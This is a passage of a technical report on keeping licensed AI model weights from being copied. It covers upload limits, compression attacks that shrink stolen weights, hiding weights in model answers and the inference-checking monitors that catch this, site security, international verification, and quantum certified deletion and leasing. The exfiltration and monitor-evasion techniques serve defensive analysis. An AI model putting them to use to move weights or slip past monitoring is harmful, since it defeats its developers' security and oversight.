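Limits on outgoing traffic can help protect model weights because the files are so large, whereas most secrets are small enough to get past any limit. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made this point about file size in February 2024. RAND (2024) listed physical limits on bandwidth among the measures that developers should start on early, since they might take five years or so to put in place. By May 2025, the AI company Anthropic had introduced what it called preliminary limits on its own systems. It hopes eventually to make them so low that a thief could hardly get a whole model out before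 the company's security staff noticed.

To stop a full copy of the 1 TB model from leaving within twelve months, the licensor has to keep the limit below

1,000 GB ÷ 365 = 2.74 GB a day

This limit is about 250 kilobits per second, the speed of an early home broadband line. Whether that is enough depends on the licensee's work. If the model sorts two million complaints in a year and writes 500 bytes about each, the whole year's output is 1 GB. But a server that is busy day and night could exceed the limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites a reported speed of 14,800 tokens per second for eight accelerators running a DeepSeek model. At about four bytes per token, that is 5.1 GB of text a day, nearly twice the limit.

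Compressing the text before it leaves would solve this. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) reports that gzip shrinks most text to about a third of its size, and that methods that use a language model to predict the text shrink it to about a tenth. The busy server would then send out 1.7 GB a day with gzip, or 0.5 GB with a language model. The paper also reports tests of a much more drastic method, in which a small model outside the room improves its answer using ten yes-or-no replies from the large model inside. Those ten bits closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on the easier benchmarks and 7–38% on the harder ones.

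The limit works even if nobody can interpret the traffic. If 10 GB has left the room, at most 10 GB of weights has left, however well the licensee encrypted or disguised them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. It notes that the approach depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. In the running example, the hardware would also have to belong to the licensor, because the licensee's administrator could quickly reconfigure an ordinary router.

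### How compression weakens the limit

A thief can take a compressed copy of a model instead of the original file. Engineers who compress a model for everyday use can shrink it only to a limited extent, because the result has to run fast. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can compress it further by accepting a file that needs a lot of work before it runs again.

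Their method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical groups. It then compresses the remaining errors the same way, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the lists and trains the model briefly to repair the damage.

Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight. They then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% as much text as the original training used. The compressed model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the original scored 56.5% and guessing gives 25%. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold.

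The exam score overstates the copy's quality. When predicting the next token of ordinary web text, the original was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely options, and the copy as if it were choosing among 40. A larger model, with 7 billion weights, recovered less well. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, but it got only a twentieth as much retraining, so the result doesn't show whether larger models are harder to repair.

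The most alarming figure is 160-fold compression, to 0.1 bits per weight, for a model with 70 billion weights. For this result, Brown and colleagues measured only how far the compressed weights were from the originals and did not run the full evaluations that would show whether the rebuilt model performed well. For the licensed model, these ratios would give the following.

| Version of the 1 TB model | Size | Time to leave at 2.74 GB a day | Limit that holds for 12 months |
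|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits per weight | 1 TB | 365 days | 2.74 GB a day |
| Ordinary compression, 4 bits | 250 GB | 91 days | 685 MB a day |
| 1.15 bits (tested on a small model) | 72 GB | 26 days | 197 MB a day |
| 0.1 bits (usefulness untested) | 6.25 GB | 2.3 days | 17 MB a day |

A cautious licensor should therefore set the limit well below 200 MB a day. The complaint-sorting licensee needs less than 3 MB a day, so even the strictest limit in the table would not affect it. The busy server could not meet the 200 MB limit even with the best ordinary text compression.

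Compression also leaves less time to detect a theft. If the chance of detection is 0.1% each day, as Brown and colleagues assume, a theft lasting 365 days succeeds 69% of the time, and one lasting 26 days succeeds 97% of the time.

Researchers have tested two ways of making it harder to steal weights slowly. Training a model so that its weights compress badly raised the compressed size by only 3–10%. The other defence regularly changes the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen in different weeks don't fit together. A thief can undo much of this with some algebra. Brown and colleagues recovered a usable version of one layer with little computation, though recovering a whole model looked much harder. A licensee who controls the server could avoid mismatched pieces by saving one complete copy inside the room and leaking from that.

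### Checking the answers for hidden weights

If the licensor also allows only readable text to leave, the licensee has to disguise the weights as answers to take them out. Brown and colleagues assume that at most a tenth of such text can carry hidden data. At 2.74 GB of output a day, the 72 GB version would take 262 days to leave instead of 26.

Checking answers against the model further limits how much data a thief can hide in them. A language model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers that a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation and see which token should have come out. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) have a trusted machine do this for a random sample of answers and flag tokens that the model was very unlikely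 to produce. Even honest answers don't match perfectly, because computers can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so a thief can still hide some data among the mismatches. On a model with 30 billion weights, the check limited this hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the thief could otherwise send. The researchers estimate that stealing a 1 TB model from a busy service would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

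If the same 0.5% applied to the licensed model, a limit of 2.74 GB a day would let out less than 14 MB of hidden weights a day. Even the 6.25 GB version would take about 15 months to leak. However, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that a simple alarm built on the earlier rule went off on nearly all honest traffic, and that their improved alarm missed some of the slowest leaks.

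The 2025 result also assumes that the logs and the checking machine are trustworthy and that the thief has no physical access to the hardware. A licensee that keeps the server in its own building has that access unless the licensor controls the room. The checking machine also needs a copy of the weights, so it must be erased too. The licensor could check the answers at its own offices, but it would then see the licensee's prompts, which many licensees want a local copy to prevent.

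Recording the traffic raises less of a privacy problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* describes a system in which the operator stores the data and the inspector stores only hashes of it. The licensor could later ask to see one day's traffic and check it against the hash. For a site with 100,000 accelerators, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the site's total cost. At the same cost per accelerator, drives for eight accelerators would cost about €1,800.

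### Drives, staff and visitors

A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the thief cannot use a USB drive, but the licensee's staff can, and the 72 GB version fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

A March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues illustrates what it takes to close a site properly. It is for AI companies that want to protect their most dangerous models from the best-equipped governments. In their design, the weights stay on an isolated network inside a single building, where only tested and signed software may run. Any transfer above the traffic limit must go on encrypted drives. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and they escort every visitor. Each entrance has two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. Wireless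 devices, cameras and microphones stay outside, and shielding stops radio signals from leaving.

These rules protect a company from outsiders and from a few disloyal employees. Under a licence, however, the whole organisation that runs the building may want to keep the model. In that case, having two of its employees watch each other would not protect the licensor, so one of the two has to work for the licensor. Keeping that person there day and night for a year would be expensive. A locked room that opens only with two keys, one held by each side, is more practical.

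The licensee would find this inconvenient. An engineer could not replace a failed fan until the licensor's representative arrived. A failed drive may still contain the weights, so it would have to stay in the room until the licence ended instead of going back to the manufacturer. Backups would have to stay there too.

A classified laboratory like Los Alamos probably does much of this already, for its own reasons, which makes an accidental leak much less likely. But the guards answer to the laboratory, which might not let the licensor's inspectors in. The licensor would then have to rely on the laboratory's word that the controls had worked.

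### When a state has to convince a rival

A licensor can start its record of copies on the day of delivery because the licensee has none before then. A state that trained a model itself cannot offer a rival such a starting point. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that if two governments agreed a model was too dangerous to keep, and the one that had it deleted every copy, that government might be unable to prove the deletion to the other. The paper calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

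Much of the difficulty comes from training. Developers normally train a frontier model on many machines, with copies of the weights spread across them. They also save checkpoints, which are snapshots that let them resume after a fault. A checkpoint from the last week of training may be nearly as good as the finished model, so deleting only the final version achieves little. The inspectors would have to account for all these copies, including any moved elsewhere before they arrived.

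The state's own developers are also the people best placed to keep a copy. They know where every checkpoint went and can reach the hardware, whereas a foreign spy has to break in. Barnett adds that even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run might not be enough, because someone could read the weights from a chip's physical signals. This is the weakest part of the argument when the model is large, because Qaiss and colleagues found that such attacks need many measurements. The period before monitoring began is a much bigger problem, since no later inspection can show what happened then.

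If inspectors had watched from before training started, they could in principle apply the same accounting as a licensor, but they would have to cover tens of thousands of accelerators and everyone who worked on them, in a country that might be hiding something. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, so such an arrangement is conceivable.

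Two reports examine in detail how states could check each other's AI activities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, if governments let them in. It also considers limits on the data passing between groups of chips, which would need only minor changes to existing technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three of these use technology and three rely on people. The two reports overlap on these methods:

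| Method | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Secure devices added next to the chips | One version could be ready for existing chips in under two years | Can fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
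| Power measurements | Probably hard to tell one activity from another | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Likely to be effective | Simple to set up, but of uncertain effectiveness |

The technical methods in the table all observe chips in use, so even perfect versions would miss a copy on an unplugged drive. Only people can reveal such a copy, whether they are whistleblowers, interviewees or the rival's spies (Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as another layer).

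Baker and colleagues doubt the human methods because these methods depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. They consider projects that use thousands of chips for months, which are hard to run without a large staff. But one person can hide a drive containing the weights, so whistleblowers are likely to be much less useful for detecting a kept copy than a secret training run.

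### Watching the computers instead

A hidden copy does little harm until someone runs it. If inspectors cannot show that the file is gone, they can instead try to watch every computer able to run it, as Barnett describes. They could look for forbidden uses, such as weapons research, or check that the computers run only approved models.

One way to do this is compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how an operator could prove that it had not done something. The operator's chips issue a verifiable receipt for each job without revealing confidential details. If the receipts account for the chips' full capacity, there was none left for a secret job.

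Accounts of a site's computing must be far more exact to detect unreported running of a model than unreported training. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 accelerators to train but only a few to run. Suppose a site has 1,000 accelerators and its receipts cover 99% of their capacity. The missing 1% equals the capacity of ten accelerators, far too few to train such a model in a reasonable time. But the example model used in this report needs only eight to run, so the operator could run it continuously within that missing 1%.

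Small sites are even harder to check. One proposed international agreement would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) shows how developers could avoid registering. Fifty older A100s stay within the limit but have 4 TB of memory in total, enough for four copies of the 1 TB model. Rahman therefore recommends a second threshold of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory.

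The licensed server would fall below both thresholds. Its eight H200s are about as fast as eight H100s and have 1,128 GB of memory. Rahman chose the thresholds to prevent secret training, and they would not stop someone from running a hidden copy. The model would just fit on two H200s if compressed to 250 GB. To catch a copy running on so little hardware, governments would have to register and inspect machines that universities, hospitals and small companies own.

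A search for chips would still miss some. Barnett warns that smuggled chips leave no formal records, and that states may refuse to admit inspectors to military data centres. If states don't trust the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, which would also end all legitimate work on them. Barnett concludes that never training a dangerous model would be far cheaper than containing one afterwards.

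Monitoring also becomes more expensive over time. Better compression and accelerators with more memory will let the same hidden file run on fewer machines, so inspectors will have to monitor smaller systems. Although a company that licenses out a model cannot inspect other people's computers, it can expect a stolen copy to lose most of its commercial value as newer models overtake it. But a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after better models appear, so states would have to keep monitoring for as long as a copy might exist.

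## Quantum encryption with certified deletion

Unlike protected hardware, overwriting and sealed rooms, quantum encryption with certified deletion does not assume that anyone who can read a file can copy it. The sender stores a secret in the states of single particles, usually photons (particles of light). The recipient can either read the secret or prove that they have given up the chance to read it, but not both. The proof, called a certificate, is an ordinary list of bits. The method works only for a secret that the recipient has not yet opened, so it cannot certify that a licensee has deleted a model it has been running. It can help in a few cases where someone holds a model without using it.

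### Qubits, bases and copying

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. One example is a photon whose light wave vibrates in a chosen direction. To get a bit from it, the recipient chooses one of two measurements, called bases. The first basis distinguishes vertical (0) from horizontal (1), and the second distinguishes the two diagonals, also labelled 0 and 1.

If the recipient measures the photon in the basis the sender used, the result is the sender's bit. Measuring in the other basis gives a random result and changes the photon to match it, so measuring again in the right basis cannot recover the bit.

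A recipient who could copy the photon would simply measure one copy in each basis, but quantum mechanics rules this out. Write |0⟩ and |1⟩ for the two states of the first basis. One of the diagonal states is then the combination (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Suppose a machine turns |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum operations act on each part of a sum separately, so from the diagonal state the machine produces

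(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2

whereas two real copies would be

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2

A machine that copies one basis correctly therefore fails on the other.

The security proof described below allows the recipient any quantum operation, so it covers the apparent loophole of making encrypted copies of a qubit. Yamaguchi and Kempf (2025) showed in *Encrypted Qubits can be Cloned* that such copies are possible, and *Experimental demonstration that qubits can be cloned at will* (2026) reports making them in practice. The decryption key works only once, so nobody ends up with two readable copies.

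### How the scheme works

Broadbent and Islam, who made the earlier comparison with a locked safe, built the first encryption scheme of this kind. Slightly simplified, it works as follows.

1. The sender picks a random bit and a random basis for each qubit. The qubits in the first basis are message qubits, whose bits will hide the message. The qubits in the second basis are checks.
2. The sender uses a hash function to shorten the bits of the message qubits into a mask, combines the message with this mask and with a second random mask, and sends the result along with the qubits. The sender keeps the key, which consists of the list of bases, the check bits and the second mask.
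3. If the recipient is to read the message, the sender supplies the key. The recipient measures the message qubits in the first basis, recalculates the mask and removes both masks.
4. If the recipient is to delete the message instead, it measures every qubit in the second basis and sends back all the results. It does not need to know which qubits are which.
5. The sender compares the results with the check bits and ignores the other positions. Real equipment makes mistakes, so the sender accepts a small share of wrong answers.

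Once the sender has accepted the certificate, even publishing the whole key does not reveal the message. The key shows which qubits carried the mask, but the recipient has already replaced the bits in those qubits with random ones.

A toy case with eight qubits shows why cheating is hard. The message is a single bit, 0. The mask is 1 if an odd number of the message qubits carry a 1, and 0 otherwise. Here three of the four do, so the mask is 1 and the sender transmits the message flipped to 1. (The toy case leaves out the second mask.)

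| Qubit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's basis | first | second | second | first | second | first | first | second |
| Sender's bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Result of deleting | random | 0 | 1 | random | 1 | random | random | 0 |
| Result of reading | 1 | random | random | 1 | random | 0 | 1 | random |

A recipient who deletes the message gets all four check bits right. A cheater who measures everything in the first basis gets all four message bits and can pick them out when the key arrives, but has to guess the check bits. The probability of guessing all four correctly is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. With 40 check bits, it is 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

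A cheater can do better by measuring every qubit in a basis halfway between the sender's two, which gives the right bit about 85% of the time whichever basis the sender used. This cheater has a 53% chance of passing four checks and a 0.2% chance of passing 40. The mask is meant to counter this attack. With 40 message qubits, a cheater who is 85% sure of each bit can guess whether the number of 1s is odd or even barely better than chance.

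Broadbent and Islam prove a limit on every possible strategy, even for a recipient with unlimited computing power. The proof uses a form of the uncertainty principle. For s message qubits, and with uncertainty measured in bits,

uncertainty about the message bits + uncertainty about the second-basis results ≥ s

Because the checks are a random sample of the qubits, a recipient who gets them right could almost certainly have predicted the second-basis results for the message qubits too. The second term is therefore small, so the first, the uncertainty about the message bits, must be large. The hash function then turns this into almost complete uncertainty about the mask.

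By their formula, 5,000 qubits are enough for a 256-bit encryption key if half of them are used as checks. The sender can then tolerate errors in 2% of the checks, and the risk that a recipient passes the checks and still learns anything useful about the key is below one in a trillion.

### Security that lasts after deletion

This scheme needs a new secret key for each message, at least as long as the message itself. Public-key encryption avoids this because anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but it relies on some mathematical problem being too hard to solve. Normally this reliance is a permanent risk, because someone can store an encrypted file today and decrypt it in thirty years with better computers or mathematics.

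In the scheme from Bartusek and Khurana's *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022), the sender transmits the qubits openly and protects the list of bases and the masked message with ordinary encryption believed to resist quantum computers. If the recipient cannot break that encryption before handing in a valid certificate, no amount of computing power will recover the message afterwards. Cryptographers call this certified everlasting security.

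The recipient at first holds everything needed to work out the message, given enough computing power. But a recipient who does not yet know the bases can pass the deletion check only by measuring nearly all the qubits in the second basis, which destroys the mask that hides the message. Breaking the encryption later reveals the bases and the masked message, but the recipient can no longer recover the mask. An earlier public-key version, in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021), protected the message only if the recipient's computing power also remained limited after deletion.

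### Certificates that anyone can check

In these schemes, only the sender can check a certificate, because the list of bases has to stay secret until the recipient has deleted the ciphertext. An auditor or a court would have to take the sender's word for the result.

*Publicly Verifiable Deletion from Minimal Assumptions* (Kitagawa, Nishimaki and Yamakawa, 2023) uses a digital signature to let anyone verify deletion. For each qubit, the sender creates two secret numbers, one for the result 0 and one for the result 1, and publishes a scrambled version of each that nobody can unscramble. The sender attaches the numbers to the quantum state so that measuring a qubit to delete it yields a bit and its number. Anyone can then scramble that number and compare it with the published version. A cheater who guesses a check bit wrongly cannot supply the matching number, because the quantum state does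 not contain it. The sender also transmits the information needed to work out all the numbers, but only in encrypted form, for a recipient who is meant to read the message. The only extra assumption is that such one-way scrambling exists, which most of modern cryptography also assumes.

### A short key for a large file

The 1 TB model is 8 trillion bits long, and sending all of it as qubits is infeasible for now. The laboratory experiment described below handled about 1,000 photons per second. According to Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion*, earlier schemes with everlasting security under standard assumptions needed more qubits per bit at higher security levels. At a typical 128 qubits per bit, sending the model at the experiment's rate would take about 32,000 years. Chung and colleagues' scheme needs close to one qubit per bit for long messages, which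 would reduce the time to about 250 years.

A licensor would instead encrypt the file in the ordinary way and encode only the 256-bit key in qubits. At the same rate, 5,000 qubits take five seconds.

This shortcut gives up some security. A valid certificate shows that the recipient has lost the key, but the recipient may still have copies of the encrypted file. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every possible key until one decrypted it. The everlasting guarantee therefore covers only the key, and the weights stay secret only as long as nobody breaks the ordinary encryption. *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (Dey and Safavi-Naini, 2026) also uses AES, but only to hide the bases, and it uses qubits for every bit of the message. After deletion, the message can't be recovered even if someone later breaks AES.

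As with cryptographic erasure, the licensor has to destroy its own record of the key, because a certificate covers only the qubits the recipient held.

### A recipient who has the key can always pass

The cheater's 1/16 chance of passing in the toy case assumes the cheater doesn't know the bases. A recipient with the key can measure qubits 1, 4, 6 and 7 in the first basis to read the message, then measure qubits 2, 3, 5 and 8 in the second basis to get every check right. The recipient fills in the other four positions of the certificate at random, and the certificate is always valid. Broadbent and Islam therefore release the key only after the recipient has produced the certificate.

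A deletion certificate is evidence that the recipient never decrypted the message, provided the sender is sure that the recipient did not already have the key. This does not work for an ordinary licence, because the licensee needs the key on the first day and can then copy the decrypted weights. Even a perfect certificate in month twelve would not show that those copies were gone. If protected hardware keeps the key from the licensee, the assurance comes from the hardware, and the quantum encryption adds little.

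Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Bartusek and Khurana describe a version in which a server works on a client's encrypted data and afterwards certifies that it has deleted the data. Their version assumes that the server behaves honestly during the calculation, but Bartusek, Goyal and colleagues remove this assumption in *Software with Certified Deletion*. In principle, a licensee could run a model this way without ever seeing the weights. I don't expect anyone to license a large model like this, however, because the model's answers would come out encrypted and the licensor would have to decrypt each one. The licensee would also have to run all 500 billion weights on a quantum computer, since measuring the qubits partway through would spoil the deletion.

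Ananth, Poremba and Vaikuntanathan (2023) point out in *Revocable Cryptography from Learning with Errors* that taking back a key someone has already used is a different problem, and it requires the key itself to be a quantum state.

### Sealed deposits

Certified deletion suits a copy that someone keeps in case of need but hopes not to open. The licensee in the running example might worry that its licensor will go bankrupt. If the key broker shut down, the licensee would have a terabyte of data it could not decrypt and months left on its licence. Software customers address the same worry through escrow, where a third party keeps a copy of the program and hands it over if the supplier fails.

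Bartusek and Khurana provide a suitable design that splits a secret between two parties. A bank could hold the encrypted weights and the qubits, while a law firm held the list of bases and the masked key. Neither could open the model alone. If the licensor failed, they would combine what they had and give the licensee the key. If the licence ended normally, the bank would measure its qubits and send the licensor a certificate. After that, the two could not recover the key from what they held, even if they later decided to cooperate or one company bought them both.

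With two ordinary key shares, the bank could keep its share while claiming to have deleted it, and the licensor would never know. The quantum version prevents this, but it does not help if the bank and the law firm conspire before the bank issues the certificate, because together they can read the key and still pass the deletion check.

A customer could also use a certificate to cancel an order. Broadbent and Islam give the example of a borrower who sends a lender an encrypted cheque for the loan plus 15% interest, with the key to follow on the due date. If the lender wants its money back early, it proves that it has deleted the cheque and so gives up the interest. Similarly, a licensor could deliver next year's model in advance, encrypted, and refund any customer who certified deletion before the release date. The licensor would know that the customer had not read the key. But if the licensor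 later published that key, any customer who had kept the encrypted file could open it, so the licensor would have to use a separate key for each customer.

### Laboratory results and the storage problem

The equipment is fairly simple because the sender prepares qubits, and the recipient measures them, one at a time. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) reports the first demonstration, carried out at the University of Ottawa. The team encoded the bits in the twist of single photons' light waves. They also tried photons with four or eight distinguishable states instead of two, which can carry more information.

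| States per photon | Measured error rate | Highest error rate the protocol tolerates | Message bits per message photon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96% | 11.00% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 18.93% | 1.60 |
| 8 | 7.2% | 24.70% | 1.85 |

The error rates were well below the limits, but photon loss was a much bigger problem. The source produced about 22,000 photons per second, and about 1,000 per second made it through the apparatus.

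Sending photons outside a laboratory is becoming routine. *Robust quantum encryption demonstrated over high-speed internet network* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that three companies sent quantum keys down a fibre-optic line carrying ordinary commercial traffic. A deposit could use similar photons, though the companies did not test certified deletion.

In the Ottawa experiment, the recipient measured each photon on arrival instead of storing it, so it had to choose immediately between reading and deleting. A sealed deposit needs a quantum memory, a device that holds qubits without disturbing them. Hufnagel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a practical one had "not yet been fully realised". A bank without one could measure every qubit in the first basis and write down the results. This would keep the deposit available, but the bank could no longer produce an honest deletion certificate.

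They suggest avoiding long storage by having the sender keep sending the same secret in fresh qubits, while the recipient certifies deletion of each delivery until it wants to use the secret. For escrow, the bank would still need a memory that lasted from one delivery to the next. Otherwise it would have to delete each delivery before knowing whether the licensor would be around to send another.

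A storage time of little more than a minute would be enough, if the memory could hold 5,000 qubits for that long with few enough errors. The licensor would send a new deposit every minute, and the bank would then delete the previous one and send its certificate. That makes 525,600 deposits a year. If each carries a risk below one in a trillion, the total risk for the year is below one in a million. If the deposits stopped arriving, the bank would read the last one before it faded. If the bank read a deposit without permission, it could not produce the next certificate, so the licensor would find out within about a minute.

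## Leasing programs and keys as quantum states

Certified deletion does not suit an ordinary licence because the licensee has to open the model on the first day. Quantum leasing is meant for this case. The licensor encodes a program or key as a quantum state, which the licensee can use during the term but not after a valid return or deletion. Cryptographers have worked out how to lease several kinds of key and some very simple programs. Nobody has a method for anything like a language model, partly for mathematical reasons and partly because the equipment does not exist.

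### Copy protection, software leasing and key leasing

The strongest of the three notions is copy protection, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2009. A vendor turns a program into a quantum state that the customer can run on any input but cannot turn into two states that both do the program's job. Coladangelo, Majenz and Poremba (2022) explain in *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* that preventing exact copies would not be enough, because a cheater might split the state into two parts that look nothing like the original but both work.

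In secure software leasing, the licensee returns the quantum state and the licensor tests it. If it passes, the licensee can no longer run the program. *Secure Software Leasing* (Ananth and La Placa, 2020) proposed this weaker alternative to copy protection because, more than ten years after Aaronson's proposal, nobody had proved a copy protection scheme secure without assuming an imaginary helper device. Copy protection generally provides leasing too, since a licensee who could return a valid program and keep using it would have made two working programs. The reverse does not hold for a fixed-term lease, because its guarantee does not cover a licensee who never returns the state.

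Secure key leasing applies the same idea to cryptographic keys. *Public Key Encryption with Secure Key Leasing* (Agrawal, Kitagawa and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for keys that decrypt messages. Key leasing covers only keys, but it protects them against more kinds of cheating than software leasing does. For a decryption key, the order from strongest to weakest is as follows.

| Notion | What a cheater must be unable to do | Procedures the cheater may use |
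|---|---|---|
| Copy protection | Turn one working key into two | Any |
| Key leasing | Return a valid key and still decrypt | Any |
| Software leasing, as first defined | Return a valid program and still run it | Only the official one |

### How a software lease works

Ananth and La Placa's definition has four algorithms:

1. Gen creates the licensor's secret key.
2. Lessor takes the secret key and a program C and produces the leased quantum state.
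3. Run takes the leased state and an input x and calculates C(x). The licensee uses this one.
4. Check uses the secret key to test whether a returned state is valid.

A cheater processes the leased state into two parts, returns one and keeps the other. The lease is secure if, for every cheater with a realistic amount of quantum computing power,

Pr[Check accepts the returned part, and Run on the kept part gives C(x) with probability at least β for every x] ≤ γ

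Here β is how reliably the kept part has to work before it counts as a pirated program, and γ is a negligible probability.

Since measuring a quantum state usually disturbs it, one might expect the program to work only once. But the licensee measures only the answer. If the answer was almost certain beforehand, measuring it reveals almost nothing new and barely changes the state. If Run gives a wrong answer with probability ε, the licensee can undo the calculation and recover a state within a distance √ε of the original. (The distance runs from 0 to 1 and limits how well any test can tell the two states apart.)

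These small disturbances add up. The licensee in the running example sorts two million complaints. This bound keeps the total disturbance below 1% only if √ε is at most 0.01 ÷ 2,000,000, so Run may give a wrong answer only about once in 4 × 10¹⁶ runs.

### Why it matters which procedure a cheater uses

The definition counts a kept program as pirated only if it works with Run, the official procedure. Ananth and La Placa's own scheme shows that this is a serious restriction. Their leased program has three parts: a quantum token that nobody can copy, an obfuscated version of the program (scrambled so that people can run it but not understand it), and a mathematical proof that the licensor assembled the package correctly. Run checks the proof and the token, and stops if either is wrong. Otherwise, it runs the obfuscated program, which is ordinary data.

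A cheater can therefore copy the obfuscated program, return the whole package, and run the copy without checking for a token. The scheme still meets its own definition of security, because the cheater is not using Run.

The restriction makes sense if the licensor controls the machines. *Secure Software Leasing from Standard Assumptions* (Kitagawa, Nishimaki and Yamakawa, 2020) gives the example of a video game borrowed for a console such as the Xbox. After returning the game, the customer can no longer play it on a proper console, and a copy that runs only on an irregular one does the company little harm. But a licensee that owns its server can delete the check. The licensor would need protected hardware to prevent that, and such hardware can already withhold an ordinary key.

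Coladangelo and colleagues removed the restriction for a very simple kind of program. A point function outputs 1 for one secret input y and 0 for everything else, like a password check. Their scheme uses the same two measurement bases as certified deletion. The licensor picks a random string v and encodes each of its bits in a qubit, with y determining the basis for each one. The licensor also supplies a hash of v. To test an input x, the licensee reads the qubits in the bases that x specifies and compares the hash of the result. The right input recovers v, while a wrong one almost certainly gives some other string. (The real scheme first stretches y with another hash function, so that an input with one wrong bit does not pass half the time.)

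If the licensee returns the qubits and they pass the test, the licensee can no longer distinguish y from a random input by any procedure.

### Two kinds of program that nobody can lease

Aaronson observed that copy protection is impossible for any function that a user can learn from its outputs. For example, the outputs of f(x) = ax + b for two different inputs are enough to work out the secret numbers a and b. Leasing fails for the same reason, because the licensee can write its own program for f, return the leased state undamaged, and keep computing f. Even a password check is safe only until the licensee finds the password, because the licensee then knows everything the program does.

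Aaronson also showed that copy protection is possible for every function that users cannot learn this way, given a suitable quantum oracle, which is an imaginary black box that everyone can use but nobody can open. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) describes this result and the slow progress since then. It remained possible that someone would find a real replacement for the oracle and protect every unlearnable function.

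Ananth and La Placa ruled this out, under certain assumptions, by designing an unlearnable program that nobody can lease. It contains two secrets, a and b, and works as follows:

- On input 0, it outputs an encryption of a, together with a locked program that gives the decryption key to anyone who supplies an encryption of b.
- On input a, it outputs b.
- On any other input, it outputs 0.

Someone who can only submit inputs to the program and see its outputs gets the encrypted a but cannot read it, and so never finds the input that produces b. Someone who holds the program, even as a quantum state, can use homomorphic encryption to run it on the encrypted a without decrypting it. This produces an encryption of b, which opens the locked program and releases the decryption key. The holder can then decrypt both a and b and write an ordinary copy of the program. Because the result of each step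 was almost certain, the holder can also undo the calculation and return the leased state in good condition.

The proof assumes that homomorphic encryption works for quantum programs and that a problem called learning with errors is hard even for quantum computers. The problem is distinguishing linear equations with small random errors from random numbers, and much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on its difficulty. The known homomorphic schemes for quantum programs also assume that encryption stays secure when someone uses it to encrypt its own key.

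This result rules out a method that works for all unlearnable programs. It does not show that any useful program is impossible to lease, since the counterexample is one that *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* calls "contrived".

### What cryptographers have built

Decryption keys are the greatest success so far, because Agrawal and colleagues can lease them using any secure public-key encryption. Their basic version starts with two ordinary key pairs, and the sender encrypts each message under both. The leased key is a quantum combination of the two decryption keys, k₀ and k₁:

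(|0⟩|k₀⟩ + |1⟩|k₁⟩)/√2

Both keys decrypt to the same message, so the licensee can read it without disturbing the combination. The licensor tests a returned key by measuring whether it is still this combination.

A cheater can measure the leased key to get either k₀ or k₁ at random, which is an ordinary key that can be copied. But the state the cheater then returns passes the test only half the time. Agrawal and colleagues reduce the cheater's chances by using many such keys together, all of which the licensee needs for each message. With 40 of them, a cheater who measures every one passes with probability 1/2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

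A licensee who never intends to return the key can still measure all 40 and decrypt indefinitely. The lease only prevents the licensee from also making a valid return. The licensor learns that something is wrong, but needs another way to penalize the licensee.

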